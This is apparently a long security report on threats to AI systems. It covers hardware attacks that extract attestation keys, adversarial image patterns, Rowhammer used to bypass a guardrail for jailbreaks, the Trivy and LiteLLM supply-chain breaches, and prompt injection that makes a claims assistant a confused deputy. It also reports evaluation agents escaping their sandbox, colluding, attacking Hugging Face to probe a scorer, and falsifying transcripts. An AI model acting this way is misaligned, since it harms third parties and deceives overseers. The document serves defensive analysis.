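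Checks on files can't catch an insider who photographs a screen. According to California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets to Send to Iran*, prosecutors allege that former Google engineers photographed hundreds of computer screens, and that one of them took about 24 pictures of a work screen the night before a trip to Iran. Blocking uploads wouldn't reduce this kind of loss, but limiting what appears on the screen would.

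### What the controls cost

Waiting for approval slows research. A researcher who starts twenty experiments a day can't get a second person to review each one, and a colleague asked to do so would soon approve them without reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for a few consequential actions, such as exporting weights or changing a system that customers use. Separating teams does less visible harm, because researchers may repeat a failed experiment or miss an error that someone on another team would have spotted.

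Monitoring also flags innocent people. In a laboratory with 5,000 employees, five of them thieves, software that flags 80% of thieves and 1% of everyone else would flag four thieves and about fifty other employees. More than nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent. If the security team then used nationality or family ties to decide whom to question first, the burden would fall mostly on foreign staff.

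There is some basis for that worry. Chhabria, who later let Ding's theft convictions stand, said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Another judge acquitted the scientist Anming Hu of defrauding NASA over research grants, finding no evidence that he intended to deceive the agency. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* quotes his lawyer's claim that the FBI "concocted a crime where one did not exist". Neither case shows how many researchers leave or decide not to apply, but an AI developer that recruits worldwide has reason to care. Two-person approval has an advantage here because it can apply to everyone, including the chief executive, and nobody has to guess who is disloyal.

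Whistleblowers are a harder problem because an employee who copies safety test results for a regulator may look, in the logs, exactly like one who copies them for a competitor. According to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026), OpenAI has faced heavy criticism from its own employees, amid allegations that it disregarded the need for regulation. Staff with such complaints may keep quiet if they expect the security team to trace every document they open. A company can offer a reporting channel that its managers and security staff can't monitor, and forbid using security logs to identify who used it. Employees would still have to believe that the company would follow this rule when the complaint was about its own leadership, so a channel run by a regulator or another outside body would be easier to trust.

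## What does physical access add?

Physical access can mean contact with a machine or control over what its sensors observe. Oskar has both kinds. He can touch the insurer's branch server if he gets into the cupboard where it is kept. He can also change what a customer's photograph shows without going near a computer, because he has access to the car door in the picture. MITRE's entry on physical environment access covers only the second kind.

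Someone who can touch a server can switch it off, remove a disk or plug in a device. Disk encryption makes a stolen disk useless to anyone without the key, but it doesn't protect a running machine, which has to hold the decrypted data in memory. A developer that keeps its weights on rented servers therefore has to trust the servers' operator, unless the hardware can hide the memory from that operator.

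### Encrypted memory and proof of what is running

Confidential computing is meant to shield data even from the cloud provider, according to the Belgian university KU Leuven. The processor sets up a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory it encrypts with keys that the operating system never holds. Intel's SGX can isolate part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others. An administrator who copies the protected memory gets only encrypted data.

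The customer also needs evidence that the protection is switched on, and remote attestation provides it. When the software starts, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the result with a key that should never leave the machine. The manufacturer vouches for this signing key with a certificate. The customer checks the certificate and the signature, compares the hash with the expected one, and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights.

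Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), many of them made by NVIDIA. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends the protected area to them. The system encrypts the connections between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs, so that weights, prompts and answers stay protected as they move. *C8s* (2026) explains that the GPU produces its own attestation report, but trust in the whole system still depends on the main processor.

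Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, discuss a weakness that any such encryption has to avoid. If the same message always produces the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper can learn from the repetitions. NVIDIA's GPUs therefore use a number *n* that changes with every message *m*:

**c = E(k, n, m)**

Here *k* is the key and *c* is the ciphertext. Two identical messages now look unrelated. If someone records an old message and sends it again, it fails to decrypt because the receiver has moved on to the next number.

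### Reading the memory bus

Intel and AMD server processors encrypt main memory differently. In place of a changing number they use *a*, the address where the data sits:

**c = E(k, a, m)**

Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext as long as the key is unchanged. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but was discontinued partly for performance reasons. The server design greatly increased the memory a TEE could use.

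In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploit this repetition. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Ability to read and write SGX-protected memory; also breaks AMD's protection |
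| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel key that certifies attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

The WireTap figures come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. TEE.fail extended the problem to current servers, which use the newer DDR5 memory.

In WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacker only observes encrypted data. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* how this can reveal a key. To sign a message, the processor generates a secret, single-use random number. It splits this number into short pieces and uses each piece to look up an entry in a table of precomputed values. If each piece has four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit number requires 64 lookups. The attacker can't read the entries, but can build a dictionary that matches each ciphertext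 to its place in the table. Each lookup in this example then reveals four bits of the random number. Anyone who knows that number and the finished signature can calculate the signing key with simple arithmetic. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation.

They also had to route the right data through the interposer. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for these protections, and their equipment could monitor only one of 16 channels. They modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel, and forced the processor to fetch it from memory instead of its internal cache. An attacker therefore needs control of the operating system as well as a few minutes with the motherboard. Oskar would fail at the insurer's server because he has no password, but a technician with administrator rights or anyone who owned the machine could succeed.

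Battering RAM uses an interposer to interfere with the signals on the bus so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't protect. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, within the $1,000 budget that RAND gives its weakest grade of attacker. Designing the attack took far more skill than RAND assumes at that grade, though someone copying the published design would need less skill.

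### What a stolen key can obtain

The extracted Intel key lets an attacker sign false attestation reports on any computer. A customer who checks one will find a valid certificate, a valid signature and the expected hash, even though the software runs with no protection.

This also undermines attestation for GPUs. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer and presented it as their own, alongside a forged report for the main processor. They did this with two applications built on a toolkit called dstack, one for hosting programming notebooks and one that provides an interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any protected area. The researchers needed to forge only the main processor's part of the evidence and did not have to break the encryption inside the GPU.

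For a model developer, the most worrying consequence is that the thief can stay away from the victim's building, so guards at the developer's data centre would make no difference. Suppose the developer of the insurer's model let customers run it on their own premises, and sent the decryption key to any server that passed attestation. A thief could buy a suitable second-hand server, extract its attestation key at home, forge an attestation report and receive the weights.

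Better protection for attestation keys alone would not solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that runs private contracts inside SGX. They read a private key directly from one machine's protected memory and used it to get the network's master key, without attacking the attestation system.

### Is the operator an attacker?

Intel said that attacks like WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside what its memory encryption protects against, as it had stated in a 2021 publication, and that it would not list them as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for the newer attack of that name. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also puts physical attacks out of scope and announces no plans for a mitigation.

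The chipmakers published these limits in advance. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator, who has physical access. Chuang and colleagues make this criticism of blockchain networks in particular, some of which let anyone join with a machine at home as long as it passes attestation.

NVIDIA's position is harder to reconcile with Intel's and AMD's. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks", including interposers on memory, among the threats that confidential computing should stop. They exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks. Yet they leave protecting the host's memory to the processor's manufacturer, and Intel and AMD both decline to promise protection against interposers. A customer who read only NVIDIA's white paper could reasonably expect more protection than the complete system provides.

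Newer designs have the same gap. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about a large model and the operations performed on it, excludes from its threat model attackers who tap the memory bus or swap the GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also describes NVIDIA's part of the system as proprietary and hard to inspect. The lack of a published, comparable break of the GPU itself is therefore only modest evidence that it is secure.

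A software update can't fix the deterministic memory encryption in existing processors, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has ruled out changing it this way. Intel recommends an integrity mode on its newer processors that gives some extra protection against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM, but doesn't present it as a remedy for passive listening.

In the meantime, customers can check who manages a machine. Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes that a cloud provider record each processor's unique identifier and sign a certificate for it. A customer first performs the usual attestation, then compares the identifier in the attestation with the one in the provider's certificate. The thief with a server at home would fail this second check, even with a stolen key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the thief's own processor. In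 Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, the check added about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

Such a certificate proves that an organisation once registered a processor, but not where the processor is today, so a provider would have to revoke the certificate promptly if somebody stole or resold the machine. Sakurai also assumes that no attacker can touch the provider's machines. Researchers at KU Leuven name data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes as possible attackers, and say that Battering RAM leaves no trace. The customer therefore still has to trust the provider's physical security and staff, though perhaps with better reason than before, since a large provider has a reputation to lose.

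Confidential computing still has some value under these conditions, because an administrator who never enters the building can't install an interposer. But some attacks on the hardware's secrets don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The researchers ran their own code on outdated firmware in the chip's security processor, then extracted the secret seed behind the key that signs attestation reports.

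### Patterns that a camera misreads

An attacker can alter a scene without any electronics. In the best-known example, a few stickers on a stop sign cause image software to classify it as a speed limit sign, although a person still recognises it as a stop sign.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the insurer's software estimates a repair cost from a photograph of 10,000 pixels. It multiplies the brightness *xᵢ* of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight *wᵢ* and adds up the results:

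**s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ**

If an attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by *ε* and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, the estimate rises by

**ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|**

Suppose the weights have an average size of €0.50. Changing each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.02, which few people would notice, then adds 0.02 × €0.50 × 10,000 = €100. A sticker can have the same effect by changing fewer pixels more strongly. If it covers 400 pixels, or 4% of the picture, and changes each by 0.5, it also adds €100.

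Real image models are more complex than simple sums, but an attacker who has the weights can still calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, adjust the pattern slightly in the best direction, and repeat. MITRE says patterns made with this full access work best against the model they were designed for. Without it, an attacker can design the pattern on a similar model and hope it also works on the target, or send many trial images to the target itself, where the owner may be watching.

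Printing adds difficulties. The printer may not reproduce the colours, the light changes, and the camera may be far away or off to one side. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern *δ* that works on average over many simulated views of the object *x*:

**maximise (1/N) Σⱼ s(tⱼ(x, δ))**

Each *tⱼ* stands for one combination of distance, angle and lighting.

Distance and angle matter a great deal because they determine how much of the pattern the camera can record. For a flat pattern of width *w* at distance *d*, turned away from the camera by an angle *θ*, the width in pixels is roughly

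**f · w · cos θ / d**

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With an *f* of 1,000, a sticker 20 centimetres wide spans 100 pixels at two metres but only 10 at twenty metres. Turning it by 60 degrees halves both figures. Fine detail that works in a close photograph will have disappeared at the longer distance.

A moving car is also a harder target than a claims photo because its camera records the sign many times. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car takes about two and a half seconds to get from 40 metres to 5 metres from a sign. In that time, a camera recording 30 frames a second captures the sign about 75 times, larger in each frame, and the car's software can compare those frames with one another and with a map. A pattern that fools the classifier in one still picture may therefore have no effect on the car. Test results mean little unless they give the success rate against the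 complete driving system over a realistic approach.

Photos submitted with a claim give the attacker more control. A customer can choose the distance, the angle and the light, take fifty pictures and send only one. Marta could edit the image file before uploading it, so she wouldn't need a printed pattern. A sticker on the door is useful mainly to Oskar, who wants to influence a photo that an honest customer will take. He also has simpler methods, such as painting on scratches.

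MITRE's ratings slightly support the idea that crude methods matter more. MITRE grades the maturity of each technique, and it rates manual, trial-and-error modification of inputs as "realized", but access to the physical environment and more mathematical ways of designing an input only as "demonstrated". The insurer could counter many of these tricks by asking for a second photo from a different angle, or by sending a person to inspect expensive damage. An inspector would probably notice both the sticker and the paint.

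### Side channels, from the board to the network

A side channel is information that a machine leaks through its physical behaviour instead of its intended output. Some side channels require contact with the circuit board, while others work from a rented account or a distant network.

An attacker with access to the circuit board can measure power consumption, heat or electromagnetic signals while a model runs. Because these vary with the calculation, researchers have been able to recover simple neural networks from a device's emissions. Banerjee and colleagues also mention lasers, and note that devices such as bus monitors can record traffic between components. The pattern of transfers between parts of an AI system may reveal what an agent decided to do, even if the attacker can't read the contents.

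Some of the machine's own instruments can serve the same purpose. Performance counters record how hard the hardware is working so that programmers can find slow code, but a spy could use them to infer what somebody else's model is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that NVIDIA's full confidential mode disables these counters and the debugging port. The mode also restricts what the server's remote management chip can access, since a technician could otherwise use that chip to control the whole machine remotely.

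A tenant on the same cloud machine may be able to corrupt data without physical access, by using Rowhammer to flip bits in memory. A single flipped bit can greatly change a model weight. Many models store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which five bits hold the exponent. A weight of 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, and flipping the leftmost bit gives 11110, which changes the weight to 32,768.

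Banerjee and colleagues used Rowhammer against a guardrail, a separate model that judges whether a request is safe. Their target also rewrote incoming requests, which tends to break carefully worded jailbreaks. They exploited a code injection flaw to bypass the rewriting and flipped bits to bypass the guardrail, so the jailbreak reached the main model unchanged. They point out that retraining the guardrail wouldn't remove the underlying weakness in the memory. Error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits.

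An observer on the network doesn't need access to the machine. Encryption hides the words of a chatbot's reply but usually not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. If a service sends each word as soon as the model produces it, longer words make larger packets. An observer who has collected traffic from many conversations on known topics can train a classifier to guess the topic of a new one. "Approved" and "declined" both have eight letters, so packet sizes alone wouldn't distinguish them, but the packets for the sentences that follow probably would. A provider can make guessing harder by adding random padding or sending several words at once, though this uses some extra bandwidth or adds some delay.

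The claims assistant sends each reply in a single email, so an observer would learn little beyond the reply's length. A voice assistant, or a chat window that displays each word immediately, would reveal more.

### Machines that the attacker owns

Data centres rely on keeping people away from the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur list restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as the usual measures. An outsider carrying an interposer would have to get past all of these, and a technician who installed one would risk being seen on camera. Physical attacks there are likely to be rare, but KU Leuven claims that they leave no trace, so a provider might not know if one had happened.

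An attacker may own the car, robot or phone that runs the model. Owners can open the case, attach instruments and take as long as they like, without breaking in. If every device contains the same model, opening one can reveal the weights used in all of them. MITRE warns that an attacker can verify an attack once and then use it against many devices that run copies of the model. For example, a car owner could test a misleading sign on their own car in a garage, then put it up beside a public road to mislead other cars that run the same model.

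If the insurer moved its damage estimates into a phone app to save money, Marta could extract the model from her own phone, use its weights to design a pattern, and test it as often as she liked without sending the insurer any requests. Or she could skip the photograph and alter the app to report whatever figure she chose. Encrypting the model on the phone would slow her down, but the phone must decrypt the model to use it, and she controls the phone. Attestation would give the insurer some evidence that she hadn't modified the app, though she could still point the camera at a doctored door. The insurer would do better to treat the app's estimate as a claim by the customer and recalculate the payment on a server she doesn't control.

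## Where does the line between insider and outsider break down?

A stolen attestation key lets an ordinary computer pass for a protected one, much as a stolen password lets one person pass for another. If Marta logs in as Daniel, the insurer's software lets her do whatever his job allows, although she has never worked there. Attackers can also get an insider's access through a supplier's software, or by misdirecting an agent that already has it. An agent can even misuse its access with no attacker involved.

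### When Marta logs in as Daniel

Marta starts with only an email account. She sends Daniel a link to a copy of the insurer's login page. He types in his password and the one-time code from his phone, and she enters both on the real page before the code expires. She now has all of Daniel's permissions, because the software checks credentials (the passwords, codes and keys that prove who is asking) and the ones she entered are genuine.

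Marta still doesn't know what Daniel knows, such as who reviews changes to the prompt or what hours he usually works, so she will probably look around first, and her unusual searches may give her away. Two-person approval is more dependable, because it would stop Marta as well as Daniel unless she had stolen a second account. Vetting Daniel more thoroughly would not stop Marta. A hardware security key would probably have prevented the theft, because it responds only to the genuine site. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry for Python software packages, recommends these keys for developers' accounts.

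Programs have credentials too. The insurer's server identifies itself to the model's developer with an API key, and other programs use tokens, which work similarly. These credentials usually need no second factor, and many stay valid for months, so a thief can use one long after copying it. PyPI urges developers to switch to tokens that expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Sometimes a programmer leaves a key in a file that anyone can read, and an attacker doesn't have to steal it.

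### A scanner, a library and a training-data company

Suppliers need some inside access to do their work. A contractor may have an account or a badge, and a cloud host controls the machines. A software library (reusable code) also gets access, because it normally runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. If the insurer's serving software can read the database password, so can every library inside it, even though the insurer never interviewed the people who wrote them. Some model files can also contain code that runs when a program loads them.

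In early 2026, attackers exploited this through Trivy, a free Aqua Security tool that scans software for known flaws. They then moved to LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The table combines both projects' accounts of what happened.

| Date | Access before | Access after |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | None, but Trivy's build system was misconfigured | A privileged token for Trivy's release process |
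| 1 March | The token, which Aqua tried to cancel along with other credentials | Credentials that Aqua missed |
| 19 March | The missed credentials | The attackers' code running wherever users ran the altered Trivy |
| 24 March | LiteLLM's publishing credentials, taken through Trivy | The attackers' code on machines that installed the altered LiteLLM |

Aqua's partial clean-up on 1 March let the attack continue. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has 50 credentials to replace and a 98% chance of finding each one. Its chance of finding them all is

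**0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%**

so it would more often than not leave the attackers a way back in.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a Trivy add-on to their own code. Customers who referred to the add-on by one of those labels ran the new code without changing anything. It collected secrets before running the real scan, so the results looked normal. Aqua contained this within about three hours, but the attackers regained access and published two more malicious versions on 22 March. Aqua found no sign that the attack affected its commercial product, which adopts changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

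LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner on its own code. *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), by Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, describes three conditions that let the altered scanner take the publishing credentials. LiteLLM had not fixed which version of Trivy it used, every step of its build process shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing credentials. Correcting any one of these would probably have stopped the attackers at that point. They published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, beginning at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that these versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. The project's public source code stayed clean, so a customer reviewing it would have found nothing wrong.

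LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's download figures support the longer time. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would be only 68,000 installations of all versions combined in 40 minutes. In 152 minutes there would be about 258,000, and the malicious versions would account for 46% of them. That fits PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations fetch whichever version is latest.

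The number of downloads can exceed the number of victims, because an automated build may download the same package many times a day. Users of LiteLLM's official server image weren't affected, because the image specifies exact versions of its components. But some people could have installed the malicious code without choosing LiteLLM, because another package they used depended on it.

If the insurer's serving software had installed one of these versions, the attackers could have collected the database password and the API key for the rented model. That would have given them some of Daniel's access without any prior relationship to the insurer or contact with anyone who worked there.

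PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and fingerprint of each package, and a "cooldown" that blocks very recent releases. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM, but it would delay urgent security fixes unless the operator made an exception. It also depends on someone else finding the malware in the meantime. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload.

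The European Commission was among the victims of the altered scanner. The attackers stole keys to its Amazon cloud account on 19 March, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), and the Commission's security staff received alerts about unusual activity five days later. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that the attackers took about 91.7 GB of compressed data, including names, email addresses and email contents. One stolen key also carried management rights that could have let them into other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no indication that they went further, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026).

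Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack. Fortune (2026) also cites unconfirmed reports that the breach might have exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) cites a WIRED report that Meta paused its work with Mercor. Even if Meta's own network had been perfectly secure, it would have had reason to worry about the data its supplier held.

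Later in April, Bloomberg reported that a private online group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted release. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the report, the group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed where to find the model from information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* notes that the group reportedly didn't exploit a conventional software flaw. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, so the case is not yet confirmed. If the report is right, the member with the contractor's access was an insider by CISA's definition, while the others had no authorised access but could use the same model.

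### The confused deputy

Marta doesn't need Daniel's account if she can get the claims assistant to act for her. The assistant would then be what security researchers call a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to a system folder where it kept statistics. The folder also held a billing file. A user with no permission to change that file told the compiler to save output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permissions instead of the user's.

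The claims assistant can make the same mistake with Marta's email, because it can search records and make payments while she can only send messages. If *c* is the ceiling for each payment, *r* the number of payments the system can make in an hour, and *t* the hours before somebody notices, the most she can obtain in payments is

**c × r × t**

With a ceiling of €300 per payment, 20 payments an hour and 12 hours before anyone notices, Marta could obtain up to €72,000. Her permissions and resources don't affect that amount. A state intelligence service sending the email might write a more persuasive message, but it could obtain no more through the payment function. If the insurer limited total payments to €2,000 a day, neither attacker could get more than that.

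The insurer can also limit the assistant to the permissions of the customer whose claim is open. The database rule that limits which correspondence the assistant retrieves could apply to every search, using a customer number that comes from the claims system and never from the model's output. An instruction to fetch everyone's data would then return only data that customer was entitled to see. This requires the insurer to know who the customer is, and an email address is poor evidence because senders can forge it.

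Some work needs wider authority. For example, the insurer must compare claims from different customers to detect fraud. It could give that job to a separate program that can't send messages or make payments, and have staff review the results. The program might still treat a planted instruction as legitimate, but it would have little power to act on it.

### Agents with no attacker behind them

An agent can also exceed its instructions without an outsider giving it new ones. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US government should treat this as an insider risk. They call a model "misaligned" when its goals, and therefore its actions, differ from what its developers or users intended. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

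Pistillo and colleagues reduce official definitions of insider risk, including CISA's, to two conditions: authorised access to something valuable, and actions that can damage national security, whether on purpose or not. They argue that AI models meet both. Models now run on classified US military networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used the military's GenAI.mil platform. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail, disclosed information without permission and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues point out that these tests don't prove a deployed model will behave the same way, but they consider the capability reason enough to prepare.

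Most existing insider policies refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. The memo recommends testing each model in the circumstances where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would limit the harm if testing and monitoring failed.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 can be used to test the argument outside a staged experiment, although it happened during internal evaluations and not in government. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had never planned to release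 the main model involved.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of them found publicly exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and started from these to break into the company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and by 20 July its staff had connected the alert to the intrusion.

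The agents appear to have been trying to pass their test. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said they had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. By then the agents had found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to also check how they got them. OpenAI's later account supports METR on this point and reports that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

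METR's conclusions are better supported than the first disclosure, but its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the report notes a removal.

### Which parts of the insider definition fit an agent?

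OpenAI's agents fit both elements of Pistillo and colleagues' definition well, because they had authorised access to part of the company's research environment and used it to cause harm. The definition covers unintentional harm, so it applies whether or not a model can intend anything. But it would also cover a faulty backup program that deletes the wrong files. Agents resemble human insiders more closely than such a program does because they adapt. When OpenAI closed some of their routes in early July, they found others within days.

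Human motives are harder to apply to AI agents. Insider programmes look for signs such as debt or a grievance against an employer, which an agent doesn't have. OpenAI said its models weren't acting with malicious intent, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical report as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Operators could instead watch for an agent that keeps working on a task after repeated failures, and give it an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

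Vetting a model also differs from vetting a job applicant. A developer can put the same model through thousands of staged temptations, which no employer could do to a person. But the agents in July reasoned at length about how the scorer would judge them, and a model that does this may behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested. Approval also covers every copy of a model, so every copy will have any weakness that the tests miss.

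Two-person approval can be weaker when both reviewers are copies of one model. Two independent reviewers who each miss a harmful action 10% of the time will both miss it 1% of the time, but two copies that make the same mistakes could both miss it 10% of the time. Having a person or a different model give the second approval would reduce this problem.

Deterrence hardly carries over from human insiders to AI agents. A human insider risks dismissal, disgrace or prison, and although some people ignore the law, an employer can expect most to take these penalties into account. OpenAI isolated the weights of the main model after the incident, but neither account suggests that the prospect of this restrained the agents. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

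Monitoring is still useful if agents can't alter the record. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the command shown wasn't the one that had run. OpenAI would need a log on a system the agents can't change, which is the same remedy that works against Daniel. It would also need to respond faster, because the agents took only three days to get from their main message board to the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Linwei Ding copied Google's files over about a year.

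Somebody also has to act on what the monitoring finds. An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The managers who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant this was, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. With human insiders, too, a manager might know about a worrying employee while the security team does not.

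The agents also turned one another into confused deputies. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, although it had no authority to approve anything. Human staff can usually check whether an order came from a manager. Agents need an equivalent check, such as digitally signed instructions and software that refuses any action not signed by someone with authority.

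Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders, since motives, vetting and deterrence all differ. Their recommendations of limited access and continuous monitoring are more convincing, because these measures suit both people and models. They also suggest that AI models may pose a higher risk than human staff because insider programmes cover only the staff. This claim is less convincing without a comparison of actual losses, and it overlooks the technical controls that agencies already apply to software.

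### Fixed class or stage of an attack?

The July incident was an insider attack on OpenAI and a remote attack on Hugging Face, so neither label alone describes it for both companies. The agents started with authorised access to an OpenAI test environment and gained administrator access to a research cluster. They also gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, starting from the internet with no prior access. Hugging Face's staff contained the intrusion before they knew that it came from OpenAI or what the agents were trying to do.

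It is therefore better to treat the access someone gains during an attack as a stage of the attack. The insurer could trace the routes to its customer database and find that they include a stolen password, an altered library and Daniel's own account. Limiting how many records one account can read in an hour would slow all three attackers. Better login security would stop only the password thief, and vetting would address only Daniel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly introduce insider-threat programmes, supply-chain checks and divisions within the network at the same security level.

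Where an attacker starts still matters for other decisions. Anyone with an email account can attempt Marta's attack, while only a few employees have the permissions Daniel starts with, so the insurer should expect far more attempts like Marta's. The insurer can require background checks for Daniel and security terms from a contractor, but it can't impose requirements on Marta. Some of what insiders have, such as the knowledge in an engineer's head, is also hard for an outsider to obtain by any series of steps.

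If someone suddenly raises the payment ceiling from Daniel's account, the security team should suspend the account before it knows whether Daniel or Marta was using it. After stopping the attack, the insurer will also need to know who was behind it, because it may need to investigate Daniel or may only need to give him a new password and a hardware key.

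## Which routes do attackers use most?

If the insurer's customer records leaked, the most likely culprit would be an outsider working remotely. Data on past breaches clearly show that outsiders cause most of them, but include little about AI systems and almost nothing about the theft of model weights. The evidence on those comes from catalogues of known attacks and from expert judgement.

### What the breach records show

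The fullest breach data here come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, combines its own investigations and publicly disclosed incidents with anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurance brokers. The report covers 22,625 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders were responsible for 88% and insiders for 12%. Most of the outsiders were organised criminals, and state-affiliated groups made up close to 15%.

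Most of the insider breaches, 1,750 of them, were employees' mistakes rather than attacks, such as sending records to the wrong person. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766, or 3.4% of all breaches. The most common motive for misuse was convenience, at 60%, as when someone emails company data to a personal account to work from home. If that proportion holds for all 766, only about 300 breaches, a little over 1% of the total, involved an insider who acted for money, out of spite or for some similar reason. Verizon knew the culprit's role in only 89 of the misuse cases.

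Verizon's definitions lower the insider share. Verizon counts former employees as external, whereas CISA counts them as insiders. Verizon also puts suppliers in a separate category, and when an attacker breaks in through a supplier, it attributes the breach to the attacker.

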